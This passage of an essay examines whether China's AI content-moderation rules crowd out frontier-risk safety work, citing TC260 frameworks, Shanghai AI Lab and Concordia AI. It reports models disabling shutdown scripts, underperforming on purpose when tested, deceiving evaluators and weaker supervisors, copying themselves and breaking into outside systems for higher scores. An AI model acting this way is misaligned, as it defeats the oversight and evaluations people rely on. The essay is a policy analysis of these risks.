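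Concordia AI wants more research of this kind and chose the papers itself, so its exact figures call for some caution. But the papers it describes clearly cover subjects other than censorship. *AI Safety in China #17* includes a paper on "weak-to-strong deception", in which a capable model misleads a weaker one that supervises it. Later Chinese papers covered the safety of protein-design models and the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

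Some institutions work on both content risks and frontier risks. Shanghai AI Lab, which helped to draft the official content test, also produced SALAD-Bench, which has more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological harm and cyberattack. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results. This suggests that content work doesn't always use up a laboratory's whole capacity for safety, though the situation may be different at a small company with two safety engineers.

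### What Chinese officials have published on frontier risks

TC260, the committee behind the official content test, has also written about frontier risks. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, covered them in some depth. The second version, in 2025, warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones, and discussed the falling demand for human labour. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the warning about open-source models but found the proposed remedy, a general call for better security assessment, unsatisfying.

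TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes further and warns that a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It refers to reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also covers agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. One of its principles is that AI must always remain under human control.

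TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also runs the filing system, so the officials responsible for political content evidently know about these dangers. But the framework is advisory, so a company can ignore its passage on deceiving evaluators and still launch its chatbot. The content standard is part of the process for bringing a chatbot to market, and a company that fails its questions on subversion may have to wait.

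Chinese experts have taken part in international work on the same risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' government safety institutes. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a shared list of research priorities that includes loss of control. Its steering committee had members from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and Berkeley. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic researchers drew attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

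### What content moderation can contribute

Work on content rules can also help with severe risks, because many of the methods are the same. Another team could use CHILLGuard's training method on questions about making a pathogen. The team would need biologists to write the labels, but not a new kind of filter. Unlearning can target dangerous knowledge as well as copyrighted books, though in both cases some of the material may remain in the model.

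These methods help much more when a person asks for something harmful than when a model does something harmful that nobody requested. A filter trained on rude or seditious questions has nothing to flag if an agent is given a harmless task and breaks into another computer to complete it. Scoring 1,000 sampled answers may not help either, because a model that detects the test could behave well until it is over.

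Recent results fit this distinction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse of leading models were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. We would expect this if developers had relied too much on content moderation methods, but loss of control may also be a harder problem. The think tank behind the low ranking for that risk also found that most coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

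The European complaint is the reverse, that the EU's code neglects fundamental rights in favour of severe risks. Both complaints assume that work on one harm comes at the expense of another, and publication counts alone can't test that assumption. Suppose a laboratory's papers on content rise from ten to 30 a year and its papers on severe risks rise from five to ten. Work on severe risks has doubled, but its share has fallen from a third to a quarter. The content rules displaced work on severe risks only if the laboratory would have written more than ten papers a year on those risks without the rules.

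Staff records would help more than another count of papers in judging whether filing requirements displace other safety work. If a company moved engineers from cyberattack tests to political questions before filing and moved them back after approval, the filing would be the likely reason. If it hired new people to write the political questions and kept its engineers on cyberattack tests, there would be little sign of displacement, however many questions the new staff wrote.
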